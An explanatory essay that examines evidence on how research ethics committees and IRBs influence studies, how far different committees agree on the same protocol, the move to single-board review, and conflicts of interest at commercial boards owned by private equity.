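The French files allow a partial comparison between the protocol changes that committees required and those that researchers made themselves. Before approval, the committees raised sample size 71 times and eligibility 116 times in their major revisions. After approval, investigators amended 416 of the 976 protocols, citing sample size 156 times and eligibility 143 times. Researchers often alter these parts of a study once it is under way, for example because too few patients are joining. They may therefore have made some of the committees' changes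 themselves a few months later.

### Two boards with different rejection rates

The rejection rate is a poor measure of a board's influence. Suppose two boards are each responsible for 100 planned projects.

Board A rejects 10 of the 100 studies it reviews. Eight of these were about to be dropped anyway because their funding had fallen through, so Board A changes only two decisions. It asks for no important changes to the other 90, and nobody alters a plan in anticipation of its review.

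Board B changes 18 decisions. It rejects one project that would otherwise have gone ahead, and it leads 12 other teams to make changes they would not otherwise have made, such as excluding patients with weak hearts from a drug trial. Five more teams drop or alter their plans before submitting them because they expect the board to object.

| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Projects rejected | 10 | 1 |
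| Rejected projects that would have gone ahead | 2 | 1 |
| Projects reshaped | 0 | 12 |
| Projects deterred | 0 | 5 |
| Decisions changed | 2 | 18 |

Board A looks ten times as strict as Board B if we count only rejections, but Board B changed nine times as many decisions. Real committees usually publish only their rejection figures.

The totals also don't show which board did more good. If one of the two projects that Board A stopped would have killed a participant, and the five that Board B deterred were harmless surveys, Board A may have done more good.

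### Rubber stamp or deterrent

A committee that approves 98 out of 100 studies may be approving whatever it receives, or it may have deterred researchers from submitting anything it would refuse. Varga found that some people who study animal ethics committees take high approval rates as a sign that the committees don't work, while others reply that there is no standard for how many proposals should fail.

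A third possibility is that others screen out bad studies before the committee sees them. Funders turn down weak proposals, and universities and companies check protocols before submitting them. The committee would then be right to approve nearly all the studies it receives, but would deserve little credit for their quality.

Evidence from the Kyrgyz committee gives some support to the first view. Kudaibergenova and Jain compared the committee's letters with the protocols and concluded that it often failed to flag critical ethical deficiencies. They also found no lay members taking part, although the committee's own procedures require them. However, the records did not identify about half of the panel members. This is two researchers' judgement of one committee, but it is better evidence than the absence of rejections because they looked at what the committee had let through.

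The British committees send most applications back, so it is hard to call them rubber stamps. But the share of provisional opinions doesn't show whether they are strict about risk or only about forms.

The prospect of review has not stopped researchers from submitting faulty paperwork. About 64% of British applications received a provisional opinion in 2005–06 and 71% in 2015, even though applicants could easily have found out what committees usually ask for. They may take more care over a dangerous procedure, which could get the whole study rejected, than over a form they can quickly correct.

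Limited evidence from Sicily suggests that researchers adapt when they know what reviewers will expect. The committee there required changes on privacy about once a month until May 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and about once every two months for the rest of that year. Benfatto and Drago credit the regulation with making the rules uniform. If they are right, the committee made fewer requests because applications had improved, not because it had become less careful. But only four trials needed such changes in those seven months, and the pressure on researchers came from a law with heavy fines as well as from the committee.

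A fall in applications is also weak evidence that ethics review deters research. The Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* shows that the number of studies receiving a final opinion in the United Kingdom fell from 5,276 in 2018 to 3,869 in 2024, then rose to 3,990 in 2025. The Authority attributes the fall to a move towards fewer, larger studies and to changes in how students do research in the health service.

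Independent experts could check whether a committee approves studies without proper scrutiny by reading a sample of approved protocols and looking for serious dangers the committee missed. The experts would sometimes disagree, as committees do. But if they found many approved studies with the same obvious danger, such as no plan for stopping a trial when patients get worse, a high approval rate would suggest that the committee's review was too lax.

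If they found almost none, deterrence would be only one possible reason, because the researchers might have been careful anyway. Early drafts and grant applications sometimes show what a team planned before it began writing for the committee. Interviews could then establish whether the committee, the funder or a colleague led the team to change its plan.

A change in the rules would give a stronger test of whether review deters researchers from planning risky studies. A country might stop requiring review for one kind of study, such as trials of exercise programmes, but keep it for similar ones. If researchers then start to plan riskier exercise trials while the other studies stay the same, review had been deterring them. If the plans don't change, either the committees had little deterrent effect or researchers had other reasons to be careful. Researchers would still need the committees'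 old letters to show how many exercise trials the committees had blocked or changed after submission.

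## Whether different committees reach the same decision

Two committees can have the same approval rate and still approve different studies, so testing whether they agree requires sending both the same project. A team in England sent a planned trial in premature babies to 12 research ethics committees. Nine approved it and three refused.

A split like that is evidence that committees affect decisions, because committees that approved everything would never disagree. It doesn't show whether they improve those decisions.

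By 2007, researchers in Europe and the United States had published at least 26 articles comparing how different committees judged the same protocol. All 26 reported differences in what the committees asked researchers to clarify or revise, but only five reported that some committees approved a protocol that others rejected. Most of the articles were anecdotal accounts by researchers seeking approval for a study. A team whose committees all agree has little reason to write such an article, so five in 26 doesn't show how often committees reach opposite decisions.

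### The same application at many English committees

The trial in premature babies, called WHEAT, compared two common practices, feeding babies as usual around a blood transfusion and withholding feeds. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out. The committees did not know that the researchers were also studying how committees made decisions. One committee approved the trial at once, one refused at once, and ten asked for a written response. Of those ten, eight then approved the trial and two refused.

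All three refusing committees considered opt-out consent ethically invalid, and two of them thought it inappropriate for any randomised trial. Nine committees objected to a statement in the parents' information sheet about the benefits of taking part in research, but eight of them accepted a different wording.

Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the WHEAT minutes and those from two Health Research Authority exercises. In these exercises, the Authority sends many committees a real application that has already received its final opinion. One application was for a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, and the other was for a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who share a bed with a parent.

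| Study | Committees | Verdicts | Chance that two committees picked at random agreed | Average share of a committee's topics that at least half the committees raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% | 23% |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% | 35% |
| Premature babies (final opinions) | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% | 32% |

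The fourth column comes from counting the pairs of committees that agreed. The fifteen committees in the herbal medicine exercise form 105 pairs. Of these, 36 agreed on a provisional opinion and 15 on an unfavourable one, for a total of 51.

Committees probably disagree about the verdict less often than the two exercises suggest. Members knew it was an exercise and could not question the researchers, so some may have refused a study over doubts that a short conversation would have settled. But a quarter of the WHEAT committees refused even though they could get answers.

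For the last column, Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments in each committee's minutes into topics. The committees raised 130 topics about the herbal medicine trial, but only eight of these appeared in the minutes of at least half the committees. Across all three studies, only one committee shared more than half its topics with most of the others.

This score counts any mention of a topic, whether approving or critical. It is also lower when a committee notices a real danger that the others missed. A low score therefore shows that committees spend their time on different topics, but not which of them reviewed the study badly.

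### The 2009 undercover test

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes how GAO investigators sent three US boards a study that none of them should have approved. The investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk.

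The investigators chose three independent IRBs that required little initial paperwork. The first asked only for small changes, such as a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade education could read, then voted 7–0 to approve the study. In its minutes, the board called the device "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device, but a search of the agency's online database would have cast doubt on that claim.

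The other two boards rejected the study. One asked for the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned, and the other wanted to see the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. A member of the third board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators withdrew it before either board reviewed it further.

The three boards were chosen for their light paperwork, so the case can't show how often boards disagree. These three disagreed because two looked for evidence that the device was safe, while the first accepted the company's word. Boards can also agree and be wrong, as when none of the three questioned the forged licence.

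The board that approved the study was Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told BioWorld that the trial had looked low-risk and that boards did not have to check applicants' credentials. Coast soon announced it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

### Same verdict, different conditions

Committees that all approve a study can still give its participants different protection. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) compares 16 American IRBs whose hospitals took part in one trial of ventilator settings for patients with injured lungs. It covers the practices the boards allowed and the consent forms they approved. The comparison could not reveal any refusals, because it included only hospitals in the trial.

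One board waived consent, five allowed relatives or patients to consent by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to take part. Federal rules list the basic elements of a consent form, such as the foreseeable risks and a statement that taking part is voluntary. Three of the 16 forms contained every element, six lacked one, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. The easiest form required about eight years of schooling to read and the hardest more than thirteen.

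Waiting times also vary. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* follows two protocols, one sent to 19 German boards and the other to 16. No board objected to either, but the final vote took from 0 to 130 days. A slow board can therefore keep a hospital out of a study that the board would eventually have approved.

A single condition may also affect which hospitals take part. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* covers hospitals that considered joining PARITY, an international study. Of the hospitals that joined, 82% had a committee that would waive consent, compared with 47% of those that did not join. Hospitals that did not join were also about twice as likely to require a legal review. They may have had other reasons for staying out, such as too few research staff.

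Committees sometimes agree on everything. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes an American study of ways to improve care at 14 hospitals. Thirteen hospitals had their own boards review the study, and one accepted another board's approval. No board required changes to the protocol or the consent form. This is good evidence of consistency on an easy case, but it also means that 13 separate reviews did not change the documents.

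### Agreement beyond chance

Two committees that approve nearly everything will agree on most projects, even if they never reject the same ones. For example, if they each approve 95 of the same 100 projects and reject none in common, they still agree on 90.

| | Committee B approves | Committee B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A approves | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Committee A rejects | 4 | 1 | 5 |
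| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The two committees agree on 92 of the 100 projects, so their raw agreement is 92%. If each had instead picked its five rejections at random, both would approve a project 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both would reject it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. They would therefore agree on 90.5% of projects, on average, by chance alone.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

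kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. The figure is low because, of the nine projects that at least one committee rejected, both committees rejected only one.

Kappa can be misleading too, because it depends on how often the committees reject projects. If each had approved 50 of the 100 projects and they had still disagreed on eight, raw agreement would again be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. Kappa is also unstable when rejections are rare. If the first pair of committees had both rejected two of the same projects instead of one, while still approving 95 each, kappa would have risen from 0.16 to 0.37.

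For this reason, analysts at Severance Hospital in Seoul used raw agreement to compare the hospital's review panels. Between 2010 and 2018, staff sent eight protocols to panels that had not reviewed them before, without telling members it was a test. Four panels took part in the early rounds and seven in the later ones. All the panels followed the same hospital rules, so differences in hospital policy could not explain any disagreement.

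The analysts compared verdicts and checked whether reviewers raised points that the staff considered essential, such as risks and benefits. A panel earned full marks for a point if both of its assigned reviewers raised it, and half marks if only the main reviewer did. It earned marks even if the comment was wrong, so two panels could score equally well when one called a placebo acceptable and the other called it dangerous.

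Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, compared the decisions of American animal research committees with those of a second committee that reviewed the same proposals. The two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee rejected a proposal, the other usually approved it.

According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, 50 committees were each to review four randomly assigned proposals from other institutions. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than researchers' accounts of their own difficulties, because nobody picked the proposals for being contentious. However, the second committee's verdict did not decide whether the experiment went ahead, so its members may have judged more freely than they would have when reviewing proposals from their own institution.

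The quality of the proposals may explain part of the disagreement. Reviewers found 61% of the 150 proposals hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. When a proposal doesn't make clear what will happen to the animals, one committee may assume less harm than another.

### Arbitrary, local or reasonable

Defenders of local review argue that committees should sometimes reach different decisions because they serve different patients and communities. Whether to enroll prisoners in the ventilator trial is a plausible example. Federal rules require a board that reviews research on prisoners to include a prisoner or someone who can represent them, so a board without such a member had good reason to exclude prisoners.

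Local knowledge doesn't explain the missing elements in the consent forms. Patients in every hospital needed to know the risks, and the same federal list applied to all 16 boards. Local knowledge also explains little of the disagreement in England, where the committees worked under the same national system. In the herbal medicine exercise, they disagreed even about what legally counts as "storage" of human tissue under a single Act of Parliament, so some of them must have been wrong.

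The split over WHEAT looks more like reasonable disagreement. The three committees that refused gave the same reason, which concerned whether parents can consent by saying nothing. Thoughtful people differ on that principle. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* treats some variation as expected because the ethical problems are difficult and each board has only a few members.

The other English decisions are harder to defend. Trace and Kolstoe found no clear reason why committees with similar minutes reached different opinions. The minutes may have left out the deciding argument, but a team whose study has been refused needs that argument to know whether to redesign the study or try another committee.

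Laura Stark, who studies how IRBs make decisions, suggests that boards differ because each relies on its own past decisions, which she calls local precedents. In the National Academies' workshop account *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, she reports that members compared a new protocol with earlier ones their board had decided and rarely reasoned from broad rules such as the Common Rule. A common alternative explanation is that some boards have less staff, time and training than others.

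On this account, a board can be consistent in its own decisions and still disagree with another board. One board might refuse telephone consent for years after a complaint about it, while another allows it because nothing has ever gone wrong. More training would not remove the difference, because each board would still compare new studies with its own past cases.

Committees disagree for several reasons, and only some of the disagreement is worth protecting. A committee that refuses studies on prisoners because it has nobody to represent them is using local knowledge, while one that approves a consent form without the risks has made a mistake. The comparisons don't show how much of the disagreement is of each kind, because most of them recorded that committees differed without establishing why.

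### Shared criteria and written precedent

The Health Research Authority has tried to make its committees more consistent by giving them a common template, which divides a review into ten areas, including scientific value, recruitment, risks and benefits, and consent. All the committees in the sleep box exercise used the template for their minutes, but they often put comments under the wrong heading. Some wrote that an area raised no issues and then listed issues from that area among the reasons for their decision.

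The scores in these exercises were low even though the committees shared a template. The template may still have helped, since nobody took the same measurements before it existed. But at most it got committees to cover the same areas, and they still raised different concerns within them.

Some writers would go further and limit committees to applying written codes consistently. Trace and Kolstoe reply that new research keeps raising problems that no code has settled. A checklist could catch a missing element in a consent form, and a ruling from the Authority could settle what "storage" means. But for opt-out consent, somebody would first have to decide which committees were right, and if that decision was wrong, every committee would make the same mistake.

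Written precedent would let boards learn from one another's cases. Stark described two archives of past decisions, one that Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto keeps for its own staff and one that the University of Otago in New Zealand hosts for anyone to read. An archive should remind boards with high turnover of their own past decisions, and show boards with long-serving members how others have handled similar studies. Researchers could also use it to show a nervous board that other boards have approved a new method.

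Archives are hard to build because researchers don't like to share the plans for current studies, and records of finished ones go out of date. American minutes are also a poor source of precedent. *Managing What You Can’t Measure* explains that the rules require boards to record reasons only for disputed decisions, and that boards often record as little as they can, presumably to limit their legal liability. A later board can see that an earlier one approved telephone consent, but not why.

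Stark gave no figures on whether either archive had made decisions more consistent. A fair test would give some boards access to an archive, withhold it from others, and send all the boards the same new protocols. Even a good archive would have limited influence, because no board has to follow another's decision.

Stark also suggested having people from the researcher's own field do the review, as some university departments already do for low-risk studies. These reviewers would know which methods are routine and which are dangerous. But they might know the researcher, so Stark suggested sending some protocols to reviewers at other institutions.

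### One committee for many sites

The United States has mostly chosen a simpler remedy, which is to have one IRB review a study for all its sites. HHS's *Single IRB Exception Determinations* explains that, since 20 January 2020, the revised Common Rule has required American institutions in the same federally funded study to rely on a single board, unless the study is exempt from review or qualifies for an exception. A federal agency can make an exception if it determines and documents that a single board is not appropriate. HHS did so for certain research in 2019 and again in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

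The FDA's rules allow hospitals to share a review but don't require it. The agency's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (September 2022) proposed requiring a single review for the multi-site studies it regulates. UAMS's *FDA proposed rule regarding single IRB* (2022) describes the change as replacing "may" with "must" and adding a list of exceptions. FDA economists expected studies to start earlier, partly because sponsors would no longer have to reconcile different boards' decisions on the same protocol.

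Nearly four years later, the proposal had not become a rule. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan published in June to speed up clinical research, describes the FDA as "considering rulemaking" on the subject. *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a July briefing from the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists rulemaking among possible future steps. The formal process can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026). If a drug company pays for a trial at 30 hospitals, up to 30 boards may therefore still review the same protocol.

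Single review takes a lot of organising. At the National Academies workshop, Pearl O'Rourke of Partners HealthCare in Boston described NeuroNEXT, a network of about 25 medical centres that study rare neurological diseases. The hospitals chosen for a study can raise local concerns before the central board fully reviews the protocol. If the board approves the study without dealing with those concerns, a hospital can drop out. This gives the board some local knowledge without every hospital doing its own full review.

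The 25 centres needed 57 agreements to set out who was responsible for what, because many had several sites. Even after everyone had signed, some centres still wanted their own boards to approve the first protocol. O'Rourke thought that single review could be faster and perhaps better, but called requiring it for all multi-site research "unconscionable". After the rules took effect, *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (2023) described the challenges as persistent.

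Single review guarantees one verdict per study, but another committee might have reached a different one. In WHEAT, if each of the 12 committees had decided for one hospital, the trial would have gone ahead at nine hospitals but not at the other three. If one committee, chosen at random, had decided for all the hospitals, the trial would have had a three-in-four chance of running at every hospital, and otherwise would have run at none.

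A bad approval also affects more hospitals when one board reviews for all of them. If Coast had reviewed a real version of the fictitious device for 20 hospitals, women at all 20 could have received it. Under local review, some of the other boards might have refused, as two did in the test, although they would have protected only their own patients.

When only one committee decides on each study, disagreements between committees no longer appear in the record. To find out whether committees still disagree, a regulator has to send the same application to several of them, as the Health Research Authority does. The choice of committee also matters more, so a company that can choose its own board has more to gain from picking a lenient one.

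## Who appoints and pays the committee

A drug company that chooses an independent IRB also pays it. A university appoints the members of its own board and employs most of them, and OpenAI employs the members of its staff safety group. Each of these organisations can therefore influence its committee without overruling it.

An organisation can influence its ethics committee by appointing agreeable members, setting their pay, taking its fees to another board or controlling what the committee knows. Members may also go easy on colleagues or protect the institution's reputation without being asked. Researchers have measured some of these pressures, especially members' financial ties to industry, but almost nobody has measured whether these pressures change committees' decisions.

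### The argument over fees

Independent IRBs charge for their reviews, and many of their customers are companies that want a trial approved. In *Ethics Review for Sale*, Lemmens and Freedman (2000) called this a structural conflict of interest because it comes from the board's finances, not from any member's dishonesty. They compared commercial boards to courts and tribunals, where the law treats financial conflicts strictly. A judge who earned more by ruling for one side would have to step aside, even without evidence of a biased ruling.

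Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, set out both sides of the dispute. Lemmens and Elliott pointed out that a company can choose which board reviews its trial. Delay costs the company money, so a board that asks too many questions risks losing a customer to a quicker one. On this argument, lenient boards could end up with most of the business even if every member voted honestly.

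Ezekiel Emanuel replied that university boards have the same problem and others. Universities gain money, prestige and access to new drugs from trials. Many of their boards charge companies about as much as commercial boards do, and board members review their colleagues' work.

Interviews with people who run university and hospital boards give some support to Emanuel's argument. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 American institutions. One said that drug companies send more research to institutions with a good record, so a faster review "pays off". Lemmens and Elliott accepted that university boards have conflicts too, but saw this as a reason to reform both kinds of board.

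Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), defending their commercial Canadian board in *Research Ethics Boards*, wrote that its owners had no vote and that its members were outside consultants who were paid for their time and had no stake in the verdict. This arrangement addresses the concern that members earn more by approving a study, but not the concern that the company needs its customers to come back. Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, replied that the conflict is most dangerous where regulators let customers shop around for a board.

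There is one reported case of a sponsor changing a board's decision. Lemmens and Elliott cited a *Bloomberg Markets* article that said Western, the oldest independent board, had reversed a decision under pressure from a trial's sponsor. *Research Ethics Boards*, a reply by Western's founder (Bowen, 2006), said there was never pressure to change a decision. Even if the article was right, one case doesn't show how often sponsors change decisions.

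The Swiss canton of Basel stopped letting applicants choose their ethics committee. After a scandal over trials that recruited asylum seekers, it gave each committee exclusive jurisdiction and approved no commercial ones, and the Swiss Supreme Court upheld the rules. Emanuel favoured regional organisations with no ties to the researchers. Green and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Conflicts of interest in institutional review boards*, proposed publicly funded, non-profit boards. Stephen Rosenfeld had run Western, a commercial board, and later co-founded a non-profit one.

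### Two companies and their owners

A board is called "independent" if it doesn't belong to the institution running the study, even if its owners expect a profit. GAO used FDA data to estimate which boards reviewed research on experimental drugs.

| Type of board | Share of reviews, 2012 | Share of reviews, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 48% |
| University | 56% | 42% |
| Hospital or health care organisation | 15% | 7% |

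Government boards and boards at other private organisations reviewed the rest. The data come from forms that investigators submit voluntarily. FDA officials also warned that the pandemic had disrupted research at universities and hospitals in 2020 and 2021, so part of the latest shift may have been temporary.

GAO linked the growth to an increase in industry-funded trials, private investment in the boards and federal support for single review. Single review favours independent boards because they have more experience of reviewing for many sites.

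The growing workload has gone to fewer and fewer companies. In 2021, WCG and Advarra handled about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed, or roughly 44% of the total (0.92 × 0.48). WCG was formed in 2012 by the merger of two boards, Western and Copernicus, and Advarra in 2017 by the merger of Chesapeake and Schulman. Both companies have since bought other boards. Both have private equity owners, investors who typically buy companies to sell them later at a profit.

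A company choosing between only two large boards can shop around less than Lemmens and Elliott described, but each board may have more to lose if a big customer leaves for the other.

Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that these owners put profit or speed ahead of participants' safety. Others praised the training and resources that the owners pay for. These opinions about incentives are not based on a comparison of committees' decisions before and after a purchase.

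Federal rules don't require boards to manage conflicts between their reviews and the business interests of the organisation that runs them. Ten of the 11 boards in GAO's sample had procedures for this anyway. Five of the six independent boards excluded people who ran the company's business from the review board, and four of the other five excluded officials who raised research money. Some boards ban members from owning shares in the company, or prevent investors from seeing the studies under review. These measures are sensible, but some experts told GAO there was no evidence that they lead to more ethical decisions.

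### Novo Nordisk's trials at WCG

In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, had been hiring an ethics review board, WCG, partly owned by its parent company, Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings invested in WCG in late 2019, and two Novo Holdings officials later joined WCG's board of directors. The article also appeared on Swissinfo as *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research*.

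Novo Nordisk used WCG for 17 trials between 2012 and late 2019, about two a year, and for at least 46 in the six years after the investment, about eight a year. The investment may not have caused the increase, because independent boards were taking on more work generally and Novo Nordisk was testing its main drug, semaglutide, for many new uses.

The article established that the ownership tie existed and that the companies had not made it widely known. Novo Nordisk declines to name the boards it uses, and a federal database leaves out their names. The reviews are also confidential, so there is no evidence that WCG approved a trial that another board would have refused.

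WCG also earns more from helping drug companies design trials and find volunteers than from reviewing trials. A strict review could therefore annoy a customer of its larger business. In a 2021 filing with the US financial regulator, WCG denied having a conflict of interest and said its commercial interests were separate from its reviews. It also warned investors in the filing that regulators might disagree.

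Advarra has a possible conflict of interest through Blackstone, a private equity firm that took a majority stake in the company together with another fund. The *Times* found that Advarra had reviewed trials of at least 10 drugs in which Blackstone also had an interest. Advarra said that Blackstone had never tried to influence a review. It also said that it recommended changes to the vast majority of protocols it received, but British committees show that a board can request changes to most studies without altering much that affects risk.

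One trial that Advarra approved shows how hard it is to attribute a committee's decision to who owns it. Genetic tests had shown that 274 volunteers were prone to brain injuries if they took the drug, but under the protocol nobody would tell them. Two high-risk volunteers died, and more than 100 others had bleeding or swelling in the brain. Advarra said that ethics committees outside the United States had approved the same protocol. If so, committees without Advarra's owners made the same decision.

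### Pay and speed

Most members of university and hospital boards are volunteers with other work, while independent boards can pay their members and meet several times a week. Emanuel thought academics who see board service as an unpaid burden are unlikely to review carefully. Lemmens and Elliott were more worried about experts whose livelihoods depend on a company's money. Neither side had evidence on whether paid members approve more studies than volunteers.

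The difference in speed is better documented. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, and two other boards said they took about 18 weeks. These four boards don't represent the whole country, and a slow board isn't necessarily a careful one. Some university boards try to improve a study's design as well as judge its safety, some studies also have to pass a separate scientific committee, and others are just waiting for the next meeting.

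Four former Advarra employees told the *Times* that they had worked under pressure to process consent forms quickly, and three of them described quotas. Advarra denied imposing quotas or paying bonuses for speed. The article gives the jobs of two of the former employees, both of whom edited the forms, so their accounts are better evidence of how carefully the forms were prepared than of how board members voted.

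Owners can also change who sits on a board. John Ennever, a former vice president at Western, said after a private equity firm bought the company in 2012, it replaced outside panel members with employees. He believed cost-cutting made reviews less rigorous. The firm declined to comment. An employee has more to lose than an outside consultant by annoying the owner, but nobody has compared how the two groups voted.

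### Do commercial boards decide differently?

In 2006 Emanuel wrote that nobody had directly compared how for-profit and non-profit boards performed, and Lemmens and Elliott agreed that good data did not exist. Later comparisons have mostly looked at other things. For example, *Commercial vs. Internal IRBs* (Sibilsky Enselman, Humfleet and Bashllari) covers workload and timelines at a University of Michigan cancer centre, but not what the boards approved.

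Klitzman later tried to study how boards review research for many sites. None of the major for-profit boards agreed to take part, according to Relias Media's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions*. GAO's 2009 undercover test also can't show whether independent boards differ from others, because the investigators sent their fictitious device only to independent boards.

Rejection rates would be misleading even if every board published them, because the boards receive different studies. One hospital told GAO that it may send later-stage drug trials to independent boards and review studies designed by its own staff in-house. A fair test would send the same protocols, some with serious flaws, to both kinds of board.

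Without such a test, Emanuel relied on the enforcement record. Federal officials had suspended research at Johns Hopkins, Duke and other universities, but had never suspended a for-profit board. The FDA had sent one warning letter to a for-profit board and hundreds to boards at non-profit institutions.

But far more university and hospital boards than independent boards could receive warnings. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which had ordered the suspensions, was also unsure of its authority over independent boards at the time, so it did not routinely inspect them. It completed its first routine inspection of one in 2022 and found violations.

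By contrast, GAO's figures show that 7% of FDA inspections of independent boards between 2010 and 2021 ended in the most serious category of finding, compared with 4% of inspections of all boards. But the most common problems in the FDA's warning letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures. A board can keep good records and still approve a dangerous study, so these figures don't show which kind of board protects participants better.

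### How often inspectors visit

A board's customers and owners have more influence if nobody else checks its work. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA inspected an average of 133 boards a year, or about 13% of the organisations it oversaw. OHRP averaged seven a year. It oversees more than 1,600 organisations, so at that rate it would need over 200 years to inspect them all. However, OHRP's inspections are more thorough. A team of eight to ten people reads the files of 30 to 50 studies and watches the board meet, whereas the FDA looks at up to three studies.

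Neither agency considered who owned a board when choosing which boards to inspect. In a later review, described in GAO's update on its recommendations, the FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. Independent boards are only about 2% of all boards, so the FDA was not avoiding them. The gap arose because the FDA was choosing among boards, and a few boards reviewed most of the research.

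The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as it does now. OHRP said in December 2025 that staff cuts had slowed its own improvements. Earlier that year, in a joint statement, *The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP)* (2025), four research ethics organisations had urged the government to protect and restore the office.

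### Members with ties to industry

Board members can have conflicts of interest, whoever owns the board. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 893 board members at 100 academic institutions and published the results in 2006. They found that 36% had at least one financial relationship with a company in the previous year, such as research funding, consulting work or shares, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Financial ties found among clinical trials*.

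A board member's tie to a company matters most when the board reviews that company's study. Times Higher Education reported that about 15% of members said this had happened. According to Klitzman's summary of the survey, 23% of members with conflicts never told the board about them, and 19% always voted despite the federal rule against it.

Campbell and colleagues repeated the survey in 2014. About 32% of members had an industry tie, compared with 37% of a similar group in 2005, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share of members with conflicts who did not always disclose them fell from 45% to 20%, according to GAO. In 2014, 32% still did not always leave the room during the discussion, and 25% had voted on a study in which they had a conflict.

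These surveys are good evidence that members broke the rules, and they probably understate how often, since a member who hides a tie from the board may also hide it from a survey. They are weak evidence about whether ties changed the board's decisions, because nobody compared the votes of members with and without ties. More than 85% of members in the first survey said that colleagues' ties did not affect their decisions, but people are poor judges of bias in a group they belong to.

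A member's ties can also push them towards refusal. Klitzman found that members may want to compete with researchers as well as help them. For example, a member who consults for one drug company might be unusually hard on a rival's trial.

Many boards had no reliable way to find out about conflicts. In a 2005 survey of board chairs at major medical institutions, led by Christine Vogeli, a third said their boards did not require voting members to disclose industry ties, according to Relias Media's *Many IRBs may not know member interest conflicts*. A quarter had no written policy for handling such ties.

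One of the 11 boards that GAO studied checks the doctors among its members against Open Payments, a public register of what drug and device companies pay doctors. This catches financial ties that a member has forgotten or concealed. The register doesn't cover friendships or a researcher's influence over a member's career.

### Colleagues and reputation

The co-chair of one board told Klitzman that a meeting with a researcher had been "like a *locker room*", with the men chatting as old friends. The co-chair wondered whether a regional board with no personal ties would be stricter. Another board included a trainee doctor who reviewed the work of senior staff in the same department. Colleagues told the trainee they could step aside if criticising a superior became awkward, but the trainee was content to continue.

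The think tank IFP argues that independent boards are better protected from this pressure because they don't answer to a university's leaders or its most powerful researchers. That is plausible, but these boards depend on their customers instead. A commercial reviewer who has never met the researcher may still know that the company is an important customer.

Klitzman's interviews show that people on university boards noticed these pressures, and some worried about them. The interviews can't show how many studies were approved as a result. Researchers could test for this effect by giving reviewers identical protocols, some with a colleague's name on them and some with a stranger's, and comparing the decisions.

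Concern for reputation can make an institution more lenient toward a famous trial or stricter toward a study that could embarrass it. Klitzman describes a case in which researchers wanted to use employees' health records to find out whether a university's lower-paid staff had the same access to care as its higher-paid staff. The president and administration blocked the study, citing the confidentiality of the records.

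The person who told Klitzman about the case suspected another motive, since the study might have shown that the university treated its staff unequally. Refusing the study would have protected both employees' privacy and the university's reputation, so the decision alone doesn't show which mattered more.

### What the committee finds out

A committee relies on its institution for much of the information it needs to make judgments. At many universities, a separate office handles researchers' financial conflicts. One interviewee told Klitzman that this office informs the ethics board by letter that it is dealing with a conflict, but doesn't explain how. Another board learned of a major conflict only because it shared an office with the grants department.

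Boards that receive information don't always act on it. Copernicus, a commercial review board that later became part of WCG, oversaw a trial of the antibiotic Ketek and received 83 notices that researchers had departed from the protocol. The notices didn't alarm the company at the time, and its chief executive admitted to Congress in 2008 that the board had not told the FDA about them. The failure was serious, but the case doesn't show that fees caused it.

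### Lay and outside members

An American board must have an outside member but can vote without that member present. Some university and hospital boards require an outside member at every meeting.

Outside members don't necessarily challenge anyone. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies of who sits on ethics boards and what they know. Members who were neither scientists nor employees tended to concentrate on the consent form and rely on the scientists for the rest. Several studies found that scientists and doctors dominated the discussion. This may be one reason so many of the changes committees request concern consent documents.

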